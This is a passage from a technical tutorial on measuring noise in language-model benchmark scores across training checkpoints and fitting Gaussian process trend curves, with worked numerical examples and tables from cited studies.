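$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[p_A(x) - p_B(x)]}_{\text{paired data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid x) + \mathrm{Var}(B \mid x)]}_{\text{paired prediction variance}}$$

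In the running example, the prediction noise in a difference is 3 + 3 = 6 squared points. The data noise is 4 squared points if the two checkpoints take separate tests, but falls to 0.4 if they answer the same questions and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across those questions. The standard error of the difference is then 2.5 points instead of 3.2. Sampling ten answers per question would reduce it to 1 point, because prediction noise makes up 6 of the remaining 6.4 squared points.

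Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, it was about a sixth as large for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Checkpoints from one run should resemble each other at least as closely as those two runs do, so repeated answers are likely to improve a trend estimate more than the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest they improve a single score.

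On HumanEval, testing two models on the same questions cuts the score gap needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8. Averaging many answers to each question has the same effect when the models are tested on separate sets of questions. Using the same questions and averaging many answers cuts the gap to between 2 and 4 points.

### Estimating the two parts from real answers

The simplest way to measure prediction noise is to run the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the scores. The developers of Olmo 3 did this with three runs of each of 14 models and averaged the results:

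| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.48 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.88 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.25 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.22 |

A one-point difference between two single runs would mean little on GPQA but would be hard to explain by prediction noise on MMLU.

With only one checkpoint and a few runs, this method is very inaccurate. Wang recommends using the marks on individual questions instead. If a checkpoint answers a question correctly in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $K$ attempts, the estimates are

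$$\text{prediction variance} = \text{average of } \tfrac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$$

$$\text{data variance} = \text{variance of } \hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{K} \times \text{prediction variance}$$

The subtraction matters because luck alone would make the fractions differ between questions. With five attempts in the running example, the fractions would have a variance of 0.13. Subtracting 0.03, a fifth of the prediction variance of 0.15, leaves a data variance of 0.10. Dividing the prediction and data variances by 500 questions gives the 3 and 2 squared points, respectively.

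Wang simulated 100 questions with five attempts at each and found that the estimate from whole-test scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate. In the running example, two answers per question are enough to estimate the prediction variance to within about 7 per cent, and five answers to within 4 per cent. With only the spread of five whole-test scores, the estimate would be accurate to within about 70 per cent.

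### Variation between training runs

Neither part of this split covers variation in the weights. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) published an early study of this variation, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with seven billion weights each, changing only the random seed for the starting weights, and tested each model at 21 points in training.

They compared the standard deviation between seeds with the 95 per cent confidence interval for one model's score. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so the table lists its half-width divided by 1.96 to make the two comparable.

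| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Madaan and colleagues found that seed variation was generally well below the confidence interval. The like-for-like comparison is with the standard error, however, and seed variation exceeded that on Natural Questions and MMLU. The models were still scoring close to chance on MMLU, and seed variation there fell to 0.22 when Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each option instead of its letter.

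Similar scores can also hide different abilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the largest models were outliers. Both had sudden spikes in training error, so their unusual scores reflected a real difference in how training had gone.

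### Variation between checkpoints

Training ten copies of a large model is too expensive for most developers. To find a cheaper measure of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with one billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. For each benchmark, they compared the variation between those models with the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run.

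Variation between the last checkpoints correlated closely with variation from starting weights ($R^2$ = 0.82), variation from data order (0.86) and checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation over the whole run (0.95). An $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. A benchmark that fluctuates late in one run is therefore likely to vary between seeds too. The amounts of variation can still differ, so an analyst can use variation between the last checkpoints to rank benchmarks by noise, but not as a direct substitute for seed variation.

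Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation, $s$, of the last $n$ checkpoints' scores, divided by their mean, $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar{y}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(y_1 - \bar{y})^2 + \dots + (y_n - \bar{y})^2}{n - 1}$$

Their signal is the largest score difference between any two models trained with similar computing power, divided by the models' mean score. Suppose a run's last five checkpoints score 49, 51, 50, 52 and 48, and models trained on different datasets score between 45 and 55, with a mean of 50. The noise is 3.2 per cent and the signal is 20 per cent, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.

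The signal-to-noise ratio predicted how often results from small models correctly identified which of two datasets was better for a larger model, with an $R^2$ of 0.63 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

Before using this definition of noise in a trend model, the analyst should subtract a fitted straight line from the scores, because the definition counts steady improvement as noise. For example, a run that gained 3 points evenly over its last 30 checkpoints would show a standard deviation of 0.9 points with no fluctuation. If the model's answers vary when the same checkpoint is evaluated again, the remaining scatter includes prediction noise as well as the effect of small weight changes.

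The 1.7-point range that Heineman and colleagues found on ARC Challenge over 30 checkpoints corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The standard error of a single score on a test of that size is about 1.4 points. Using the variation between checkpoints to estimate the uncertainty in the general score would therefore give less than a third of the real value, because that variation doesn't include the effect of which questions happened to be on the test.

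### Which variation to use as the yardstick

Wang objects to judging a difference between models by the variation between seeds or checkpoints, because this approach leaves out data noise and counts real differences between seeds as noise. Some seeds do produce better models, as the two PolyPythias outliers show.

Wang tested the second point by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their seeds. If all seeds were equally good, about 5 per cent of pairs should differ significantly at the 5 per cent level. More did on Natural Questions and fewer on HellaSwag. This fits Madaan and colleagues' finding that seed variation was larger than the standard error on Natural Questions and smaller on HellaSwag.

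Madaan and colleagues argue that seed variation is closer to what a developer needs when comparing two mixtures of training data. Suppose a developer trains one model on each mixture, and the model trained on B beats the model trained on A by one point on Natural Questions. A paired test might show convincingly that B's model is better. But with seed variation of 0.6 points, two models trained on the same mixture would typically differ by about 0.85 points, so the result is weak evidence that B is the better mixture.

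Heineman and colleagues add that some benchmarks look precise by the usual statistics but fluctuate heavily between checkpoints. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is one of them. The Olmo 3 developers found that their models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the rarer one, and dropped the test. Such a swing affects many answers together, so the usual standard error, which treats answers as independent, doesn't capture it.

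Both sides are right, but they are estimating different things. Wang's method works for testing whether one checkpoint is better than another. Claims about a training recipe require measuring variation across seeds, and claims about the run level require measuring variation across checkpoints. If either kind of claim is also meant to hold for new questions, the analyst has to account for data noise as well.

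### A plan for replicates

A replicate repeats a measurement while changing only one source of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' language, describes a procedure that also suits checkpoints. The analyst first runs a small pilot as a generalisability study, the method that Truong and colleagues recommend, then uses the results to calculate how many replicates of each kind the main study needs.

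| Replicate | What stays fixed | How many | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Checkpoint, questions and settings | 3 to 5 per question, at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint | Prediction noise and, by subtraction, data noise |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Training run, questions and settings | At least 20, close together | Small weight changes plus prediction noise |
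| Prompt formats | Checkpoints and questions | 3 to 5, at two distant checkpoints | Whether the format changes the trend |
| Training seeds | Training recipe and questions | 5 to 10 small runs | Variation between runs of the same recipe |

The first step is to use the same software and settings for the whole series. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that even the number of questions processed at once, or the way the software divides a model between chips, can change the scores of models that write long answers.

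The next step is to collect the repeated answers. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three attempts per question were enough to estimate the two parts of the variance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) used 30 for each set-up, but it aimed to describe the full range of results and costs. Repeating the test on three checkpoints is better than on one because the noise changes with accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, the total variance in the running example would be 1.8 squared points instead of 5. Repeating it on every checkpoint would take a lot of computing, and the Olmo 3 developers were already using 10 to 20 per cent of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the recipe for their smaller model.

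The pilot shows whether to pay for more answers or more questions. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of answers per question that makes the general score most precise for a given budget:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{\text{data variance}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new question}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}$$

If a new question costs as much as 20 answers, the best number of answers per question in the running example is between five and six. Unused questions may already exist, because some evaluators test only a sample of the questions to save money. For example, the *OLMES* (2024) evaluation standard uses 1,000 questions from any test with more than 1,500. The Olmo 3 developers went back to the full sets where they could.

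The next step is to score a group of neighbouring checkpoints, subtract a straight-line trend and calculate the variance of what remains. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints gave a standard deviation within 20 per cent of the true value for most benchmarks, but they treated the value from 30 checkpoints as the true one, and any 20 of those 30 will resemble the whole group. For independent, normally distributed scores, that precision takes about 50 checkpoints, the number the Olmo 3 developers later used. Subtracting the variance due to prediction noise leaves the variance due to small weight changes. If the scatter in the running example had a variance of 4 squared points, 3 would come from prediction noise and 1 from the weights.

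Prompt formats need only a quick check that their effect is similar across checkpoints. A format that lowers every checkpoint's score by 3 points leaves the trend unchanged, but one that hurts early checkpoints more than late ones makes progress look faster. Repeated training runs with different seeds are necessary only for claims about a training recipe. Even ten runs estimate the standard deviation only to within about 24 per cent, and small models may not vary as much between seeds as the large one.

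The noise variance for each score then depends on the target. With one answer per question, it is 3 squared points for the fixed-test score. For the run level on the same questions, it is 4 if small weight changes contribute 1. For the general score, the total error variance is 5, but the analyst shouldn't enter all of it as independent noise, because the 2 squared points of data noise come from questions that every checkpoint shares.

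## Fitting the curve

Before fitting a Gaussian process, the analyst has to choose a horizontal axis, a scale for the scores, a mean function, a kernel and a noise variance. With only a few scores, these choices can matter as much as the scores. For the scores 50, 56 and 52 from the first example, the estimated chance that the model got worse after the second checkpoint is 46, 69 or 87 per cent, depending on which of three settings is used.

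### The horizontal axis

A checkpoint's position, $t$, can be its training step, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it has trained on, the computing power used to train it or a calendar date. Within a single run, steps, tokens and computing power are usually proportional, so they give the same curve if the analyst converts the length scale. Taking the logarithm of $t$ changes the curve more.

A stationary kernel depends only on the distance between two steps, and on a logarithmic axis that distance depends on their ratio. If the length scale is one doubling, the squared-exponential correlation is 0.61 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but 0.9999 between steps 101,000 and 102,000. The fitted curve can therefore change quickly early in training and slowly later, as learning curves usually do.

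Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, studied up to 30 small language models of different sizes. They fitted a Gaussian process to each model's loss (its error in predicting text) against the logarithm of the training step. They standardised the losses by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Afterwards they converted the curves to loss against computation used, because each step takes more computation for a large model than for a small one.

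The logarithmic axis works badly for studying the end of a run. The last 30,000 steps of a 600,000-step run cover only 0.07 of a doubling, so the fitted curve can hardly change over that stretch, and the model will treat almost any real change there as noise. An analyst studying that stretch should fit it separately on a linear axis.

Releases have no common training axis, so the curve has to be fitted against calendar date. Dates suit questions such as how many points a developer's models gain per year, but assuming a smooth curve is riskier for releases than for checkpoints.

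### Accuracy, log-odds or counts

Raw accuracy is the easiest scale to read, but it is hard to model near 0 and 100 per cent. A normal distribution has no limits, so a checkpoint with an estimated accuracy of 98 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points gets a 95 per cent interval that extends to 102 per cent. The noise also shrinks near the ends of the scale, but the basic Gaussian process model uses the same noise variance for every score.

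The usual alternative is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. This scale has no upper or lower limit, but its noise grows as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the approximate standard error of a score on 500 questions, each answered once.

| Accuracy | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.34 | 0.15 |
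| 2% or 98% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.2% or 99.8% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When accuracy is between 30 and 70 per cent, the two scales give nearly the same curve, and the accuracy scale is simpler. In *Quantifying the Trendiness of Trends*, Jensen and Ekstrøm (2020) fitted Gaussian processes to public-health data such as the proportion of Danes who smoke. They point out that a proportion based on many people is approximately normally distributed, so the analyst can keep the ordinary model and adjust the noise variance. For a benchmark with $n$ questions, this means giving each score $p$ its own noise variance, $p(1-p)/n$.

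The log-odds are minus infinity when a checkpoint gets every question wrong. A common fix is to add half an answer to both the right and the wrong totals. On 500 questions, however, going from no correct answers to one then raises the log-odds by 1.1, as much as going from 50 to 75 per cent. Unless the noise variance is large enough for scores near zero, one lucky guess will look like a large gain in ability.

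A binomial likelihood avoids the problem by modelling the number of correct answers, $c_i$, out of $n_i$ questions:

$$c_i \sim \text{Binomial}\left(n_i,\ \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(t_i)}}\right)$$

The curve is still in log-odds, but the analyst does not have to convert the scores themselves to log-odds. A score of 0 out of 500 means that the accuracy is probably below about 0.6 per cent. On a multiple-choice test, the analyst can also raise the curve's lower limit from zero to the score expected from guessing.

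A likelihood that isn't normal makes the calculation harder. As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, multiplying a normal prior by such a likelihood gives a posterior (the distribution of the curve after taking the scores into account) that isn't normal and has no exact formula. The Laplace approximation finds the posterior's peak and fits a normal distribution around it. Another option is to draw random samples from the posterior. According to *Modernizing full posterior inference for surrogate modeling of categorical-output simulation experiments* (2025), people consider sampling cumbersome for large datasets, but a training run with a few dozen checkpoints gives a small dataset.

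The binomial formula also fixes the noise variance. At 50 per cent accuracy on 500 questions, it assumes a variance of 5 squared percentage points, which is correct for the general score when each checkpoint answers different questions. For the fixed-test score in the running example, the correct variance is 3. The formula does not account for noise from small weight changes either, though the analyst can add a separate random term for each checkpoint.

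Developers can sometimes replace accuracy with another measure. Heineman and colleagues tried bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It can improve while a model is still too weak to solve any problems. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. Small models' results then correctly predicted which of two larger models would do better 90 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent, or about chance. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the error in predicting a large model's score rose from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent. Bits per byte also measures something different from accuracy, because a model can assign the reference answer a higher probability without solving more problems.

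### The mean function

The simplest mean function is a constant. Jensen and Ekstrøm say that most applied work uses a constant or a straight line and lets the kernel model the rest. This usually does little harm between checkpoints, but a constant is a poor choice for forecasting a model that is still improving, because the forecast drifts back to that constant.

The alternative is to use a parametric learning curve as the mean function and let the Gaussian process describe the departures from it. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists three common formulas for loss after an amount of training $x$:

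| Name | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $ax^{-b} + c$ | Falls quickly, then ever more slowly towards $c$ |
| Exponential | $ae^{-bx} + c$ | Falls by a constant fraction of the remaining distance to $c$ |
| MMF | $\frac{ab + cx^d}{b + x^d}$ | Goes from $a$ to $c$, and can start slowly |

For accuracy, the curve rises instead. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, fits an exponential that can rise or fall. A parametric mean gives a more sensible forecast if the formula is right, and the Gaussian process can still follow a temporary dip that the formula cannot produce.

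The mean function and the Gaussian process can both explain the same scores. Jensen and Ekstrøm note that a detailed mean function leaves little variation for the kernel to explain, while a simple one requires a flexible kernel. If the Gaussian process has a long length scale, a slow rise could belong to either part. The analyst should then interpret only their sum, and the interval should include the uncertainty in $a$, $b$ and $c$. Three parameters are too many for a series of five or six scores, so a constant or a straight line is safer.

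### The kernel

According to Jensen and Ekstrøm, the smoothness of the squared-exponential kernel makes it hard for the estimate to adapt where the curve becomes rougher for a while. The Matérn kernel with its roughness parameter set to 3/2 is less strict:

$$k(t, t') = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,|t - t'|}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,|t - t'|}{\ell}\right)$$

Curves from the Matérn 3/2 kernel have a slope at every point, but the slope can change sharply. The correlation between points one length scale apart is 0.48, compared with 0.61 for the squared exponential, so the same $\ell$ allows more movement. The Matérn 5/2 kernel is between the two in smoothness.

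A random walk is rougher still. At each checkpoint the curve takes a random step up or down, and the steps are independent. Grigorievskiy and Karhunen (2016), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models*, give its kernel:

$$k(t, t') = K_0 + s^2 \min(t, t')$$

$K_0$ is the variance of the curve's starting value and $s^2$ is the variance of a step over one unit of $t$. The kernel isn't stationary, because the curve's variance grows with $t$. It has no length scale and doesn't pull the estimate back toward a mean, so a forecast stays level at the last estimate. Grigorievskiy and Karhunen also describe a version in which the slope follows a random walk too. Its forecasts continue the latest trend.

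Given Stein's objection to very smooth curves, a Matérn kernel is a reasonable default for a checkpoint series. A random walk suits a team that wants to update its estimate after every checkpoint. None of these kernels is designed for sudden jumps, so modeling one requires a different kernel or a mean function that allows it.

### Kernels made for learning curves

Some researchers have designed kernels for training runs, mostly to save computing power when searching for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step). *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) proposed pausing runs that looked unpromising and resuming them if they later looked worthwhile. Choosing which runs to pause or resume required forecasting each run's final loss from its first few steps.

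They assumed that loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value, but at an unknown rate, $\lambda$. Averaging over many possible rates, with weights from a gamma distribution $\psi$, gives

$$k(t, t') = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t} e^{-\lambda t'}\, \psi(\lambda)\, d\lambda = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{(t + t' + \beta)^\alpha}$$

The kernel depends on the sum of the two times, so it isn't stationary. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, values that Swersky and colleagues use for illustration, the variance falls from 1 at the start to 0.05 at $t = 5$. Curves from this kernel therefore vary a lot at first and then settle down. For noisy runs, Swersky and colleagues suggest adding a noise term or a second, rougher kernel.

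The assumption of steady decay can fail badly. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) notes that performance often drops for a while in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Freeze-thaw predicts a poor final result from each drop, so it may stop every run early, including the good ones.

Later work used more curves. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) used LCBench, a collection of 35 datasets with 2,000 learning curves each, to test faster ways to do the calculations. *Active Budget Allocation* uses a Gaussian process that treats each learning curve as a separate task and estimates how the tasks are correlated, so finished runs help predict unfinished ones.

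Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, did away with the kernel formula. They argue that stationary kernels can't capture the usual pattern of fast improvement followed by levelling off. If $f_1, \dots, f_S$ are complete curves from $S$ earlier runs, they use the average of those curves as the mean function and the covariance between points on them as the kernel:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} f_i(t), \qquad k(t, t') = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big(f_i(t) - m(t)\big)\big(f_i(t') - m(t')\big)$$

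On LCBench, this method predicted the rest of a learning curve better than a power law or a neural network trained specifically for the task did. Its lead was largest when the models were given only a small part of the curve.

In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the method to predict how a design change would affect a full-size recommendation model at Meta without training one. On one task, predicting clicks, copying the result from a small training run to a large model gave an average error of 2.15 times the normal variation between repeated runs. The Gaussian process cut this to 0.70. For a smaller model, the error fell from 0.87 to 0.74, a drop far smaller than the standard errors of about 0.7. The tests covered only seven design changes for the large model and 14 for the smaller one.

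For the large model, Wesanekar and colleagues had curves from nine earlier design changes. The formula above can only produce the average of these curves plus a combination of their nine departures from it, so it gives no probability to a new kind of shape. Lin and colleagues added an ordinary kernel to restore uncertainty away from the earlier data, and they recommend stronger assumptions when there are few past curves.

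None of these Gaussian process studies modelled benchmark accuracy across the checkpoints of a large language model. Loss usually changes much more smoothly than accuracy, so a kernel that works for loss may be too smooth for benchmark scores. A developer who has kept the scores from dozens of small runs could test this with Lin and colleagues' method.

### Fixing or learning the noise variance

The analyst can enter the noise variance from the pilot measurements or let the software estimate it from the scores. The usual method of estimation is maximum likelihood, which looks for the settings that make the observed scores most probable. With the scores and mean values written as lists, $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{m}$, and the kernel's values for every pair of checkpoints as a matrix, $\mathbf{K}$, the log-likelihood is

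$$\log L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}\right| - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}) + \text{constant}$$

The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term favours settings that allow only a narrow range of score series, and the second favours settings that fit the actual scores.

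Maximum likelihood is fast, but it treats the best settings as if they were certain. Jensen and Ekstrøm recommend a fully Bayesian calculation when the uncertainty matters. It averages the curve over all plausible settings, which takes longer and usually gives wider intervals.

Repeated answers measure prediction noise much more precisely than a short series of scores can. The measured variance can still be too small because it leaves out small weight changes and anything that changed after the pilot, such as the software. A sensible compromise is to fix the measured variance and estimate an additional non-negative variance. If the additional variance is large, the analyst should look for a missing source of noise or a length scale that is too long.

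Setting the noise variance too low makes the intervals too narrow. For example, mistakenly pooling five answers per question would give the general score a noise variance of 1 squared point instead of 2.6. In the three-checkpoint example below, with the longer length scale, this error would reduce the standard deviation of the middle estimate from 1.1 to 0.8 points.

### The formulas and the three-checkpoint example

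Once the analyst has settled all the choices, two formulas give the estimate at any position $t_*$:

$$\text{mean} = m(t_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\text{variance} = k(t_*, t_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

The list $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains the covariances between the curve at $t_*$ and at each checkpoint. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix gives one weight for each score. The mean is the prior mean plus the weighted sum of each score's difference from its own prior mean. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the scores.

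In this example, the scores at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 56 and 52. The prior mean is 52, the prior variance is 25 and the noise variance is 5. The noise is independent if each checkpoint answered its own random sample of 500 questions. The scores differ from the prior mean by −2, 4 and 0.

With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 2, the correlation is 0.882 between neighbours and 0.607 between the first and third checkpoints. Multiplying by 25 gives covariances of 22.06 and 15.16, and adding the noise variance to the diagonal gives

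$$\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I} = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 22.06 & 15.16 \\ 22.06 & 30 & 22.06 \\ 15.16 & 22.06 & 30 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the middle checkpoint, $\mathbf{k}_*$ is (22.06, 25, 22.06), and the weights come out as 0.2892, 0.4079 and 0.2892. The estimate is therefore

$$52 + 0.2892(-2) + 0.4079(4) + 0.2892(0) = 53.05$$

$$25 - \big(0.2892 \times 22.06 + 0.4079 \times 25 + 0.2892 \times 22.06\big) = 2.04$$

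The middle checkpoint's estimated score is 53.1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.04}$, or 1.4 points.

With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between neighbours is only 0.135 and the weights become 0.0193, 0.8290 and 0.0193. The same calculation gives a mean of 55.3 and a variance of 4.14, or a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The table also gives results for the other two checkpoints and for a Matérn kernel.

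| Kernel | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Standard deviation, checkpoint 2 | Chance that 3 is worse than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 2 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 1.4 | 46% |
| Matérn 3/2, length scale 2 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 52.8 | 1.7 | 69% |
| Squared exponential, length scale 0.5 | 50.4 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 2.0 | 87% |

The long length scale makes the three hidden values nearly equal, so the neighbouring scores work almost like repeated readings of the middle checkpoint. Both are well below 56, so they pull the estimate down. The apparent 4-point drop disappears, and the third checkpoint's estimate is slightly higher than the second's.

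Under the short length scale, the neighbours carry almost no information about the middle checkpoint. Its estimate is therefore close to the 55.3 it would have if it were the only checkpoint, and most of the drop remains. A team using this setting might go back to the second checkpoint, while a team using the long length scale would see no reason to. The scores are only 1.5 times as likely under the short length scale as under the long one, which is too little evidence to choose between them.

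The variance formula doesn't contain the scores. If the middle score had been 70 instead of 56, the standard deviation would still be 1.4 points under the first setting, even though such a score would cast doubt on the whole model. So a narrow interval isn't evidence that the model fits.

These intervals are for the curve. An interval for a new score at the middle checkpoint must also include the noise, which raises the variance to 7.04 and the standard deviation to 2.7 points.

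### The random walk as a moving average

A random walk turns the matrix calculation into a simple update after each checkpoint. Suppose each step has a variance of 1 and the noise variance is still 5. Let $P$ be the variance of the current estimate just before a new score arrives. The update moves the estimate towards the new score by a fraction $K$ of the gap between them:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K(\text{score} - \text{old estimate}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + 5}$$

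The fraction $K$ is large when the old estimate is uncertain and small when the score is noisy. After the update, the variance is $(1 - K)P$, which equals $5K$. The curve's next step adds 1 to the variance, so the next value of $P$ is $5K + 1$.

After several checkpoints, $K$ stops changing. Putting $P = 5K + 1$ into the formula for $K$ gives

$$K = \frac{5K + 1}{5K + 6} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 5K^2 + K - 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{21}}{10} \approx 0.358$$

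Each new estimate is therefore 36 per cent new score and 64 per cent old estimate. Since the old estimate was itself a mixture, the latest score has a weight of 0.36, the one before it 0.23, the next 0.15 and so on. This is an exponential moving average, which many teams already use to smooth their training curves. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give the general formula, in which $q$ is the step variance divided by the noise variance:

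$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

Solving the formula for $q$ gives $q = K^2/(1 - K)$, which shows what a team assumes when it picks a smoothing weight. With a weight of 0.1, the step variance is about a ninetieth of the noise variance. If the noise variance is 5, the curve typically moves by only a quarter of a point between checkpoints. A team that thinks its model improves faster than that should use a larger weight.

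There is some evidence that this kind of smoothing helps. Heineman and colleagues tested whether rankings of partly trained models held at the end of training. At almost every training step, rankings based on an exponential moving average were more accurate than those based on single checkpoints.

One advantage of the full random-walk model over the moving average is that it gives an interval. In the example, the variance of its estimate settles at $5 \times 0.358 = 1.79$, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The estimate is then about as precise as the average of three scores from an unchanging model.

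The Gaussian process model also handles the start of a series better than a moving average with a fixed weight. With the prior mean of 52 and variance of 25, the first five weights are 0.83, 0.51, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.37, and the running estimates for the three checkpoints are 50.3, 53.2 and 52.7. A moving average that started at 50 and used 0.36 throughout would end at 52.1. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the weights take longest to settle when $q$ is small, as happens when a model is barely improving and the test is noisy.

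Irregular spacing needs no special treatment, because the variance of the curve's movement is proportional to the gap between scores. If a team skips three checkpoints, the curve moves for four steps before the next score, so the variance just before that score is 1.79 + 4 = 5.79. The new score then gets a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.36, whereas an ordinary moving average would give it the same weight as any other.

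The full model can also use later scores to revise earlier estimates. In the example, this changes the three estimates from 50.3, 53.2 and 52.7 to 52.4, 52.9 and 52.7. In the middle of a long series, the standard deviation falls from 1.3 to 1.0 points.

Later scores also remove a bias. A running average lags behind an improving model because it includes older, lower scores. If the model gains 1 point per checkpoint, the average with a weight of 0.36 ends up 1.8 points too low, which is more than its standard deviation. Using scores from both sides of a checkpoint cancels the lag, because the later scores are too high by as much as the earlier ones are too low. The latest checkpoint has no later scores, so an unbiased estimate of it requires a trend model that includes the slope.

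## When the noise is not independent

The three-checkpoint example assumed that each score had an independent error, which is often false for real series. A score can be high because the model actually improved for a few hundred steps and then slipped back, and an unusually easy set of questions raises every score in the series.

### Brief changes look like noise

Suppose the middle checkpoint scored 56 because of a small change in the weights that later training reversed. The model really was better at that checkpoint, but a trend model with one score per checkpoint can only treat the rise as noise or bend the whole curve to follow it.

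Geostatisticians face the same problem when they sample the ground. Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, explains that the nugget can contain both measurement error and real variation over distances shorter than the gap between samples. For checkpoints on a fixed test, the measurement error is prediction noise and the short-distance variation comes from small weight changes.

Geostatisticians estimate the nugget with a graph called a semivariogram. They take half the squared difference between each pair of readings, then average over pairs that are about the same distance apart:

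$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } (y_i - y_j)^2 \text{ over pairs with } |t_i - t_j| \approx h$$

In the running example of a 500-question test, prediction noise has a variance of 3 squared points and small weight changes have a variance of 1. The graph would therefore start near 4 for neighbouring checkpoints and rise with distance as the curve moves. Two scores of the same checkpoint would give a value of 3. Someone who scores each checkpoint only once sees the 4 but can't tell how much of it comes from real differences between checkpoints. Data noise, which has a variance of 2, doesn't appear in the graph because the choice of questions shifts both scores in a pair by about the same amount.

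Software can't find the split without repeated measurements either. According to *Understanding measurement error*, a manual page for the mapping program ArcGIS, the program can estimate the measurement error if each location has several measurements. Otherwise, the user has to supply a figure.

### Why three scores barely choose a length scale

The scores 50, 56 and 52 were only about 1.5 times as likely under a length scale of 0.5 as under one of 2. This ratio comes from two terms of the log-likelihood. The short length scale fits the scores better, which favours it by a factor of 3.3. The long length scale concentrates its probability on a narrower range of series, which favours it by a factor of 2.2. Dividing 3.3 by 2.2 gives 1.5.

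That comparison fixed the noise variance at 5. The scores are even less informative if the noise variance is also unknown. The table shows the likelihood of the same three scores under six combinations, relative to the highest of the six likelihoods. The prior mean is still 52 and the prior variance is still 25.

| Length scale | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 5 | Noise variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
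| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

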